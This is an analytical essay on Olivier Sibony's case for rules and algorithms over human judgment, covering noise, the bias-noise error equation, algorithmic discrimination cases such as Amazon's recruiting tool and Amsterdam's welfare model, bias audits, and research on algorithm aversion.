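# Olivier Sibony on algorithmic bias, algorithm aversion and objections to rule-based decisions

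## The case for replacing judgment with rules and algorithms

Olivier Sibony is a French professor of strategy at the business school HEC Paris. He spent 24 years at the consulting firm McKinsey, where he became a senior partner. Much of his work concerns errors in company decisions. *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, examines one kind of error, professionals' disagreement about identical cases. It argues that this disagreement is far greater than people expect, and that a rule or an algorithm often produces better judgments because it gives the same case the same answer.

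Critics have objected to rule-based decisions on grounds of discrimination, trust and dignity. Sibony has replied in the book, in interviews he gave when it came out, and in later writing, including a book with Eric Hazan on whether people still need to decide at all. It matters who made which claim, because Kahneman tends to make stronger claims about machines than Sibony does in their joint interviews, and Sunstein has also written about algorithms on his own.

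"Algorithm" here means any fixed procedure that turns inputs into a judgment, from a three-line checklist to a machine-learning model. Sunstein, speaking alone at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gave the Apgar score as a primitive example. A doctor or midwife rates a newborn on five signs, such as pulse and breathing, and adds up the points. He said that noise "doesn't quite vanish" under the score. This makes sense because a person still rates the signs, even though the addition never varies.

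### Noise, and how an insurer measured it

Noise is unwanted variability in judgments of the same case, between people or within one person over time. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony stressed the word "unwanted". If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, and nobody values the variety. He distinguished noise from bias using the example of a kitchen renovation. Everyone underestimates how long the work will take, which is bias, but their estimates also differ from one another, which is noise.

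*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that this definition skips the hard question of which differences people should want to remove. The answer is easy for a diagnosis but much harder for a criminal sentence, because a lenient judge may think the other judges are wrong.

The book's main exhibit, in chapter 2, is a noise audit: an exercise in which several professionals judge the same cases independently, to measure how far they disagree. Kahneman was consulting for a large insurance company at the time. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* dates the study to 2015 and puts the number of underwriters at 48. These are the specialists who set the price of a policy. According to Kahneman's own account in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), the cases were realistic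 and routine but expensive, the sort of thing the underwriters saw every day: insuring financial firms against fraud. Each underwriter read a case and put a dollar value on it. For any two underwriters who set premiums *a* and *b*, the measure of disagreement was the gap between them divided by their average:

$$\frac{|a-b|}{(a+b)/2}$$

Executives at the company expected quotes to differ by about 10%, the gap between $9,500 and $10,500. Sibony told HEC Paris, in *HEC Academic Makes Noise with Study on Flaw in Human Judgment*, that they could have lived with that. The median difference was 55%, the gap between $9,500 and $16,700. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports a median of 43% for the firm's claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out. When Sibony and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert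 judgments, the median answer was also 10%.

The 55% figure is a median, so half of the pairs differed by at least that much. Some retellings obscure this. Social Science Space's *Olivier Sibony on Decision-Making* (2021) describes the differences as varying "by as much as 55 percent", which implies a maximum. Another often-repeated figure, that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, is one senior executive's estimate.

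An audit of one insurer is weak evidence about professionals in general, but the authors can point to other audits. Sibony described one at an investment firm, which gave all its analysts the same company's accounts and asked for a valuation. The valuations of any two analysts differed by 44% on average.

One advantage of a noise audit, as Sunstein pointed out in his Oxford talk, is that nobody needs to know the right answer to run one. The insurance result shows that the underwriters disagreed, but not how far their average premium was from the right one, so it can't establish whether a pricing formula would have done better. That comparison requires measuring bias and noise on a single scale.

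### The error equation

Chapter 5 of the book supplies the scale. Suppose a case has a true value and several people estimate it. Each person's error is the average error of the whole group plus that person's own deviation from the average. Square the errors, so that overestimates and underestimates both count as positive, and take the mean. The deviations sum to zero, so the cross term drops out, leaving

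$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Sibony's gloss, in his Social Science Space interview, is that noise causes exactly as much error as the same quantity of bias.

An example shows why this favours rules. Suppose underwriters quote $300 too much on average for a certain policy, with a standard deviation of $400. Their mean squared error is 300² + 400² = 250,000. A crude pricing rule that always overcharges by $450 has 50% more bias but no noise, so its mean squared error is 450² = 202,500. The rule is more accurate overall than the underwriters, as is any noiseless rule that is off by less than $500.

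The rule's advantage depends on how noisy the underwriters are. If their noise fell from $400 to $300, their mean squared error would fall to 180,000, which is lower than the rule's. Averaging independent quotes from two of the original underwriters would also beat the rule, because it would halve the squared noise to 80,000 and bring the mean squared error down to 170,000. The equation therefore supports reducing noise, and an algorithm is only one way to do that. An algorithm does, however, remove noise entirely, and it doesn't take up a second underwriter's time.

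In Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Sibony answered the common argument that random errors cancel out by saying that they cancel only in the average. An insurer that prices one policy too high loses the customer, and if it prices the next too low, it loses money on the claims. The company has made two costly mistakes even if its average premium is perfect.

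The equation rests on assumptions that come up repeatedly in the later disputes. One is that a true value exists. Chapter 4 distinguishes predictive judgments, which have something like a right answer, from evaluative ones, which weigh goods against each other or grade quality. Estimating how long a renovation will take is a predictive judgment, while deciding how severely to punish a burglar is largely evaluative. Chapter 5 concedes that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, because error itself is hard to define for them.

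It also treats errors in both directions as equally bad and penalises large errors steeply, so being $400 off counts sixteen times as much as being $100 off. The authors give the maximum load of an elevator as a counterexample, since an underestimate wastes some capacity but an overestimate can kill people. The stakes are lower for the insurer, but there is no particular reason why a lost customer and an underpriced risk should cost the same.

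And it does not matter to the total who bears the errors. This is where the word "bias" starts to cause trouble.

### Two meanings of "bias"

In the equation, bias means statistical bias, the average error of a set of judgments. People who worry about "algorithmic bias" usually mean group bias, which is systematically worse treatment of one group of people. A rule can have either kind without the other. For example, a rule might charge everyone in one neighbourhood $300 too much and everyone in another neighbourhood of the same size $300 too little. Its average error over all customers is zero, and it has no noise because it always gives the same answer, yet it treats one neighbourhood worse than the other. The equation holds for each customer separately, and each has a fixed error of $300, so the mean squared error is 90,000. It would be the same if the overcharges and undercharges fell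 on people regardless of where they lived. The crude rule that overcharges everybody by $450 has a large statistical bias but, on the face of it, no group bias.

The claim that an algorithm is less biased is different from the claim that it is more accurate, and neither establishes whether the algorithm is fair to a particular group.

Noise and group bias can also overlap, which the book's vocabulary tends to hide. The authors split noise into parts. Level noise is the difference between people's averages: one underwriter quotes higher than a colleague across the board. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when one underwriter is wary of small banks and another of new ones. Part of pattern noise is stable, and the rest, occasion noise, comes from the same person judging differently on different days. The squares of level noise and pattern noise add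 up to the square of total noise, and the authors find that pattern noise is usually the larger of the two. (Reviewers do not always keep to this scheme. Vasant Dhar, in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, calls one judge's leniency a bias, where the book would count differences in leniency between judges as level noise.)

The authors treat discrimination as a form of statistical bias, distinct from noise. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* points out that this holds only if the prejudice is shared. If a few judges are harsh toward defendants of one race and the rest are not, their harshness appears in an audit as stable pattern noise. This seems right, and it both weakens the authors' distinction and supports their case for reducing noise, since some of that noise is also unfair treatment of a group.

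### Simple rules against experts

The equation shows that a noiseless rule could beat people. Since the 1950s, psychologists have been testing whether rules actually do, and Chapters 9 and 10 of the book rely on that work.

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published the founding comparison of clinicians' predictions with those of mechanical formulas. He reviewed some twenty studies of outcomes such as academic success and the course of psychiatric illness, and the formulas generally did as well or better. A review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies. The formula was more accurate in 63 of them, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in 65. In many of these studies, the clinicians had information that the formula lacked.

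When Contagious asked whether human judgment ever outperforms simple models or AI, Kahneman replied, "It's a tie at best." Given the eight studies, that slightly overstates the case, but the record still heavily favors formulas. Even a tie is a reason to use a formula wherever it is cheaper.

Lewis Goldberg's work on models of the judge, from around 1970, gives the best clue to why a formula can beat a person while using less information. Researchers fit a simple weighted sum of the facts in each file to reproduce a clinician's past predictions as closely as possible, then use this formula instead of the clinician to predict the outcomes. Although the formula is fitted without any data on true outcomes, it tends to predict them better than the clinician does. It keeps the clinician's usual weighting of the facts and drops the departures from it. Some of those departures presumably reflect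 real insight into an unusual case, but on balance they must do more harm than good, or the formula would not predict better. Mishra (2022), in *Book Review*, likewise identifies noise as the critical reason why the model of a judge does better than the judge.

Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel compared experts' assessments of candidates for executive jobs with the predictions of ten thousand formulas, each with random weights and applied consistently. In one of their three samples, 77% of the formulas predicted later performance better than the experts did. In the other two, all of them did.

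Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that the weights hardly need choosing. His models put every predictor on a common scale and add them up with equal weights. On new cases, they did about as well as multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights. Regression fits chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones, which makes its predictions much less accurate on new cases when the sample is small. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the sample. Designing the rule still takes expertise, because someone must know which predictors to include and whether each counts for or against.

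Sibony told Contagious that some of this research is six or seven decades old and concerns very basic rules, not the recent AI trained on masses of data that people think of when they hear "algorithm." He said that "mindless consistency actually beats mindful inconsistency." He acknowledged that the gain from such rules is too modest for most people to give up their right to decide, but said the gain from AI is much larger. Kahneman added that both simple rules and AI are limited because much of the future is unpredictable, so even the better predictor will often be wrong.

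The older evidence that simple rules such as Dawes's sums are consistent also applies to a fixed machine-learning model, but accuracy has to be shown separately for each model. Sibony claimed that the machine will produce the same judgments "so long as the algorithm doesn't change," and the *Michigan Law Review* piece examines that condition. A programmer writes a traditional rule by hand, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rules from examples. Because training can involve chance, two runs on the same data can produce different models. A model can also learn the noise in past human decisions and repeat it faithfully. Showing such a model the same case twice would reveal no noise, but the errors would remain as bias.

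*Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, endorsed Sood's broader charge that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature. The charge is fair for some of the individual studies in the book, but it applies less to the comparison of formulas with clinicians, where the conclusion rests on well over a hundred studies.

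### What the authors do not claim

The three authors do not want to automate all judgment. Sibony told Contagious that automation is impossible for many important decisions, because the data do not exist or the problem is hard to code. For others it is undesirable, because the people who make the decisions resist it or the people who receive them want a human doctor or judge. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Sibony and Sunstein also cited expense and the fear that an algorithm trained on biased data will reduce noise but add bias. In such cases the three recommend "decision hygiene", their term for procedures that make human judgment less noisy, such as averaging independent opinions or scoring the parts of a problem separately before reaching a verdict.

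Dhar finds this too easy. He argues that hardly anyone thinks algorithms can replace people everywhere, and that the useful question is when they should. The book only partly answers it. Chapters 9 and 10 make a good case for simple rules where the task is prediction, the cases recur and someone can check the outcomes. Bail and hiring decisions, where researchers have since tested algorithms against people, come close to meeting these conditions.

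Sibony and his co-authors also do not want to eliminate noise entirely. Part VI of the book concerns its optimal level, beyond which further reduction is not worthwhile. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that reducing noise is probably worth the effort when a company decides how much to bid for another company, but may not be in some other cases. *An exchange of letters on the role of noise in collective intelligence* (Kahneman, Krakauer and colleagues, 2022) is a debate about whether noise can help groups discover intelligent solutions.

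Sibony and his coauthors conclude that noise reduction "remains a worthy and even an urgent goal" after considering seven objections to it. The first three are that it costs too much, that it can introduce its own errors and biases, and that people who want to be treated with respect and dignity may have to accept some noise. The other four are that fixed rules can stop values from evolving, that people can game predictable rules, that uncertainty about a penalty can deter wrongdoing, and that tight procedures can stifle creativity and make people feel like cogs in a machine.

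## Whether a biased algorithm is easier to fix than biased people

Sibony accepts that algorithms discriminate. In *On decision-making in HR*, an undated interview with the consultancy Kienbaum, he said that an algorithm trained on biased data is bound to be biased, and that all data is biased. He defends algorithms by arguing that an organisation can find and correct group bias much more easily in an algorithm than in its staff.

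Sibony argues that a biased algorithm is easier to fix than biased people. A model trained on people's past decisions learns whatever bias those decisions contain. Because the model has no noise, it applies the bias every time, which makes the bias easier to notice. The model's owner can run it on a million cases and measure how much worse one group fares. Nobody can do this with a recruiter, who sees perhaps ten people a week and whose candidates are never assessed by a hundred other recruiters for comparison. Once the owner has measured the bias, they can change the model, but they have to state what it is for, including how much of one goal to give up for another. Sibony considers this requirement a benefit, though an uncomfortable one.

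Sunstein made much the same case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), written with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. They argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, since a court can examine a model's training data and objective but not a manager's mind. They added that the law has to make organisations keep those records and open them to inspection, a condition Sibony doesn't mention in the interview.

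### Amazon's recruiting tool

Sibony's example is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had trained models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and used them to score applicants from one to five stars. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Sibony called it "stupid" to scrap the tool, because that meant going back to the people whose decisions had produced its preference for men. He thought Amazon should have treated the scores as evidence about its own hiring.

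Sibony's claim that "it would've been very easy to fix that algorithm" looks wrong in light of the Reuters account. The engineers edited the models to ignore the offending terms, but they couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Sibony supposed that Amazon was reacting to the scandal, but it had disbanded the team by early 2017, more than a year before the story came out. He is right that the old process was still biased.

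Part VI of *Noise* says that "in principle" people should be able to design an algorithm that takes no account of race or gender. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, the critical notice in the *Michigan Law Review*, doubts this, because a model can infer race or gender from facts correlated with them. Deleting a word from a model's inputs is easy, but checking that nothing else on a résumé reveals race or gender takes far more work.

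### The same bias with and without noise

Sibony also told Kienbaum that the algorithm is "just as biased on average" as the recruiter it imitates, but more reliably biased. This is true of the algorithm's scores but not of who gets hired.

Suppose recruiters compare 100 pairs of equally qualified candidates, each a man and a woman, and choose the man in 60. This could happen if they add a small bonus to every man's score and the noise in their scores outweighs it in the other 40 pairs. (If the noise is normally distributed, the bonus is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise in the gap between two scores.) An algorithm that copied their scoring without the noise would keep the same bonus, so the average gap between men's and women's scores would not change. But with no noise to outweigh the bonus, the algorithm would choose the man in all 100 pairs.

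Ties are the worst case for women. If the woman is better by twice the bonus, the recruiters still choose the man in 40 of 100 pairs, while the copy never does. So removing noise helps women when they are clearly ahead but hurts them when the candidates are close, as many will be in a strong field.

Sibony is right about detection, as the same numbers show. A manager who checks ten of the recruiters' decisions would expect to see six men chosen. Someone tossing a coin would choose six or more men over a third of the time, whereas the copy chooses men in all ten decisions. The *Michigan Law Review* notice adds a legal point in his favour. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class action over pay and promotion partly because the plaintiffs could not show that managers had used their discretion in a common way. A single algorithm would make a common way of deciding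 much easier to show.

It would also shut the same people out everywhere, an objection Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman raise in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They think one arbitrary rejection is usually not a serious wrong, but that being rejected everywhere is, as can happen when many employers use the same algorithm or algorithms built from the same data. In the example above, a woman who competes against an equally qualified man at ten firms with independent recruiters has a 0.6% chance of losing all ten contests (0.6 to the tenth power). If all ten firms use the noise-free copy, she is certain to lose them all. Creel and Hellman suggest putting some randomness back into the decisions.

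Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes a real case of this kind, in which a student with bipolar disorder applied for basic jobs at one store after another and was repeatedly rejected because of the same sort of personality test. Sibony made part of this point when he told Kienbaum that even a very sexist recruiter will occasionally hire a woman. But he used it only to explain why people notice an algorithm's bias more, and did not consider how much that occasional hire matters to a woman who needs the job.

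### Studies in which algorithms reduced bias

The strongest evidence for Sibony's view comes from American health care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2019, examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses. They had the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients, so they could compare the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

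The algorithm did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. A single change would probably not reduce the bias of several thousand doctors that much. However, the researchers found the problem only after the algorithm was in wide use, and they had access that outsiders rarely get.

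Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions using records of about 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to predict who would fail to return to court, the risk that judges had to consider under state law. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model pick which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results with the stricter judge's. In their simulations, the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

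With no requirement about race, about 90% of the people the model jailed would have been Black or Hispanic, compared with 89% of those the judges jailed. When the researchers required equal release rates for all races, the model still reduced failures to appear by about 23%, compared with 25% without that requirement. Sibony says an algorithm forces people to face this kind of trade-off, and here the loss was small. But this was a simulation, and real judges can override a model.

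Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects that such comparisons leave out how much risk justifies jailing anyone. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded from the answers that no existing tool can pick out defendants dangerous enough to detain. If they are right, a fairer and more accurate way of choosing whom to jail would still send people to jail who shouldn't be there.

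Bo Cowgill tested the idea in a hiring field experiment at a technology firm, which he reported in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2018). He trained a model on the firm's past applicants, then randomly assigned new applicants whom the model rated highly enough to either go straight to an interview or face the usual human screening. The model's picks were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and they were more productive once hired. The gains came largely from people whom screeners tended to undervalue, such as those without elite degrees or referrals.

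According to Cowgill's theory, an algorithm can correct human bias only if the human decisions it learns from are noisy enough. If screeners never let through anyone from an obscure college, the firm has no record of how such people do at interview, and a model trained on its records will go on excluding them. If the screeners are noisy, a few get through by luck, and their results show that the screeners were wrong. In the matched pairs, the recruiters hired 40 women, whose later performance a model could learn from. The noise-free copy hires none, so the next model would have no data on how women perform.

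This result is awkward for *Noise*, because an organisation that first made its human decisions more consistent and then trained a model on them might lose the variation the model needs.

### Amsterdam's correction, and its failure

The clearest evidence against Sibony is Smart Check, a model Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to select which welfare applications an investigator should examine. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes an unusually careful project. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, gave it 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality and age. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and advocates, and the council told the city to stop the project.

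In tests in 2022, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. So the city did what Sibony recommends. Its analysts reweighted the training data, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files deserved investigation and more to those whose files were fine, and did the opposite for Western applicants. After this change, the gap almost vanished. In its entry on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

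The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before, but the share of investigations that found a problem hardly improved. The city ended the pilot that November, having spent roughly €500,000 on it.

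Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but finds the reversal harder to explain. The pilot was small for comparing groups, so some of the reversal may be chance. Either way, the correction worked on the test data but did not carry over to new applicants. An owner who fixes a model has to keep measuring it, and the fix may fail repeatedly.

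Yet Smart Check also supports part of Sibony's argument. As a baseline for the model, the city measured its caseworkers' errors and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on those caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, according to the Pulitzer Center, has postponed it several times.

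### Why a model cannot be fair in every sense

Amsterdam also had to decide what to equalise. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for welfare. In both groups, a model catches 80% of the applications with serious mistakes and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. The groups differ only in how many applications contain serious mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with mistakes | 50 | 20 |
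| Rightly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 50% |

Applicants with sound applications have the same 20% risk of being wrongly flagged in either group, which seems fair. But it seems unfair that half the flags in group B are wrong, compared with a fifth in group A. To reduce group B's share of wrong flags to 20% while still catching 16 mistakes, the model could wrongly flag only four people in that group. A sound application from group B would then have a 5% risk of being flagged, compared with 20% in group A.

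No cleverer model escapes this unless it makes no false accusations at all. If *p* is the share of a group's applications with mistakes, *c* the share of those that the model catches, and *f* the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags, then

$$\frac{\text{wrong flags}}{\text{right flags}} = \frac{f}{c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When *f* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the left side must differ. A bad model can still improve on several measures at once, though it can't reach equality on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it says that reducing one kind of disparity will invariably increase another.

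Depending on the measure, a critic could call Amsterdam's first model biased against foreigners or against the Dutch. Among people whose applications were sound, it wrongly flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch ones. Among people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. These figures imply that investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating, and those judgments may themselves have been biased. The city settled on a third measure, the share of everybody in a group who was wrongly flagged.

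Sibony told Fortune India in 2024 that defining bias in an algorithm is harder than people think, and that deciding which biases to correct and which to tolerate is mostly a strategic and political question, and often a legal one. This is sensible, but it limits "easy to fix" to the engineering, which may be easy once someone with the authority to decide has chosen which biases to correct. In Amsterdam, officials made that choice, and one city councillor complained that they had informed the elected council about the project rather than asking it to vote.

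### Who checks

An algorithm's owner may prefer not to know whether it is biased, even when the bias can be measured. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who rely heavily on automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the women's ratio is 0.6. American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

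For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones that might invite a lawsuit.

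The city did little to check compliance with the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency struggled most when employers disclosed nothing, according to a summary in the Office of the New York State Comptroller's newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025). It may do better now, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has gained money, staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

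New York's experience suggests that owners won't necessarily carry out Sibony's audit just because they can. But *Null Compliance* points out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers. Eighteen published audits is a poor record, but outsiders probably still know more about bias in those firms' algorithms than about bias in their recruiters.

Passing a bias audit may not show that a hiring tool works. A tool that picked candidates at random would easily pass. Narayanan complains that vendors advertise their bias audits while, as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. He mentions journalists who found that one video-interview product scored the same candidate much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

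### Looking beyond the model

Narayanan argues more broadly that fairness is a property of a whole system of decisions, and that an algorithm's statistics are a poor measure of it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. The disparity came from how judges responded to the scores, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed it. Judges in mostly white rural counties increased releases more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did.

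Ben Green makes a related argument in *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), a manual for data scientists. In *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, Guillaud (2026) retells Green's experience with Boston's ambulance service, which wanted faster response times. Green found that many calls came from people who needed social services more than emergency medicine. He and the service proposed a dedicated team for them, which freed ambulances for emergencies. A better algorithm for placing ambulances would have left those people without the help they needed.

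Sibony agrees with these critics more than he seems to. Narayanan calls fairness measures "at best diagnostics" that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, and Sibony similarly treats Amazon's tool as evidence about Amazon. Narayanan also grants that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in a scattered human one. But Sibony would usually correct the model, whereas Narayanan and Green would often change the institution around it. The *Michigan Law Review* notice argues that the book treats AI as a "silver bullet", and likewise calls for more attention to the people who assemble the data, set the goal and decide when a model is good enough.

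They also disagree about goals. Sibony likes that an algorithm makes an organisation spell out its aims. Narayanan, following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, doubts that officials can do this in the abstract, because people discover how much they value liberty against safety only by choosing between particular policies. Somebody else then has to decide, often the engineers. This is a serious problem if a team writes down an objective at the start and never revisits it, but less so if the designers show officials several finished versions with their consequences, as in the bail study, which set a 25% reduction beside a 23% one with equal release rates.

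### Vendors' systems and language models

Sibony's view of hiring software has become more guarded. In a June 2026 interview with Yeranossian (2026, *Automation Is Not Elimination*), he said that simple algorithms and structured interviews improve hiring because they force an employer to list, rank and weight its criteria. Most AI vendors, he added, offer to spare the employer this work by inferring its preferences from its past decisions. This weakens the last step of his argument to Kienbaum, since an employer that buys such a system never has to state its trade-offs.

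The best Sibony could say for these systems was that they are cheaper and faster than gut decisions and "won't be worse". Even that is too generous, because they can make bias worse. Recruiters chose the man in 60 of 100 matched pairs, but a faithful copy of their past scoring chose the man in all 100.

The argument applies less well to language models, because their answers can vary between runs. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may rank the same résumé first today and third tomorrow. Its answers can vary even with that randomness switched off. Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that they sent a model the same request 1,000 times in this way and received 80 different answers. They traced the variation to rounding differences that depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and removed it by rewriting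 part of the software. Most employers who rent a model can't rewrite its software or stop the vendor from replacing the model.

So an employer can't assume that a language model has no noise. A model that favours men may do so in 60 pairs of résumés out of 100, as the recruiters did, which makes the bias harder to spot in a few decisions. The employer can still measure it by submitting the same pair a thousand times, then swapping the names and submitting them again, which would be impractical with recruiters. Correcting the bias is harder, because the employer usually controls only the instructions and how it uses the answers. When Fortune India asked whether generative AI could learn to correct bias, Sibony said that designers can build algorithms to control the biases they choose to correct. Asking a language model to pick the best candidate doesn't involve such a choice, but an employer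 can make a start by having the model score each résumé against stated criteria and then adding up the scores by a fixed formula.

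## Why people reject algorithms, and whether they are wrong to

Even a fair and accurate algorithm is useless if people refuse to follow it. In chapter 10 of *Noise*, Sibony and his co-authors write that people will often try an algorithm but drop it once they see it make a mistake, because they expect machines to be perfect and don't hold themselves to that standard. In chapter 11, they add that people trust their own sense of having judged well. When the facts of a case seem to fit together, a manager feels sure of her conclusion. That feeling is rewarding, and an algorithm doesn't provide it, but it depends on how coherent the story is, not on how often such conclusions prove right.

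Sibony was blunter when speaking on his own. When Kienbaum asked him about Amazon's recruiting tool, he said that people tolerate biased recruiters but not a biased algorithm because "we hate the algorithm and we like ourselves." The experiments support the claim that we like ourselves better than the claim that we hate the algorithm.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments on what people do after watching an algorithm err. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They saw a few facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how the applicant had ranked among classmates. Each of ten forecasts would earn them $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the actual rank. Before starting, they chose whether to be paid for their own ten forecasts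 or for a statistical model's.

Some participants first went through 15 practice cases, in which the researchers showed them the model's results, their own, or both. Those who saw the model's results were less likely to choose it. Most of those who saw both watched the model beat them, and even they were less likely to choose it. The model's predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and the participants' by about 27. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who did no practice cases and 2.5 among those who saw only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

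The pattern held in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people's estimates had nearly twice as much error as the model's. It also held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

Losing some confidence was reasonable, because someone who expects a sophisticated model to be nearly right learns a lot from seeing it miss by 23 percentiles. The mistake is not asking whether the alternative misses by more. Chicago Booth describes a later study in which participants believed the algorithm would do better but still kept to their own forecasts, because the researchers had told them that it usually fell short of their performance goal. In the experiments reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, however, the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller.

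### Trusting an algorithm more than other people

People who haven't seen an algorithm err often like it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. The researchers told half of them that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. On average, people moved 30% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from other people and 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically move to 149 in the first group and 152 in the second.

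Participants also gave the algorithm more weight when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. The team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite.

In another experiment that bears directly on Sibony's remark, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone how well the model performed. When participants chose between the model and another participant, 88% bet on the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own forecast. Most people were therefore willing to rely on the model, but fewer chose it over their own judgment. The results fit the sequence that chapter 10 describes and the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also preferred the model or were indifferent before they had seen it err.

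Seventy American national security professionals were harder to persuade than amateurs. They gave little weight to advice of any kind, and when given the algorithm's advice, they forecast less accurately than amateurs did. This is a problem for *Noise*, since the book is meant above all to improve professionals' judgments.

### Preferring a chance of being exactly right

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, reports nine studies with 4,820 participants and gives another reason people prefer human judgment to algorithms. They argue that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. An increase in error from zero to two feels worse than one from ten to twelve.

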